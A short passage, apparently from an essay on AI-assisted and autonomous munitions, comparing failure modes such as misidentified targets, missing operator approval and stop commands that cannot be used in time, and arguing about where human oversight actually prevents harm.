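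| Shell or fire-and-forget missile | Wrong target at launch | Nobody expects to recall it. |
| Cruise missile aimed from an AI-assisted target list | Misidentification that reviewers miss | Nobody stops an attack that looks correct. |
| Weapon that needs approval for each attack | Firing without approval | Silence from the operator no longer prevents an attack. |

The first two rows depend on operators who are paying attention. If one person is watching 20 munitions and catches a fifth of their errors, better recognition software or a second operator will save more lives than a better stop command.

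The answer can change during one flight. While a munition circles, its operator may have minutes to notice that the software has mistaken a fire engine for a radar truck, and a broken stop command is then the most serious defect the munition could have. In the last two seconds of the dive, nobody could use the command, so the fire engine crew's safety depends entirely on whether the software identified the vehicle correctly or the operator caught the mistake earlier.
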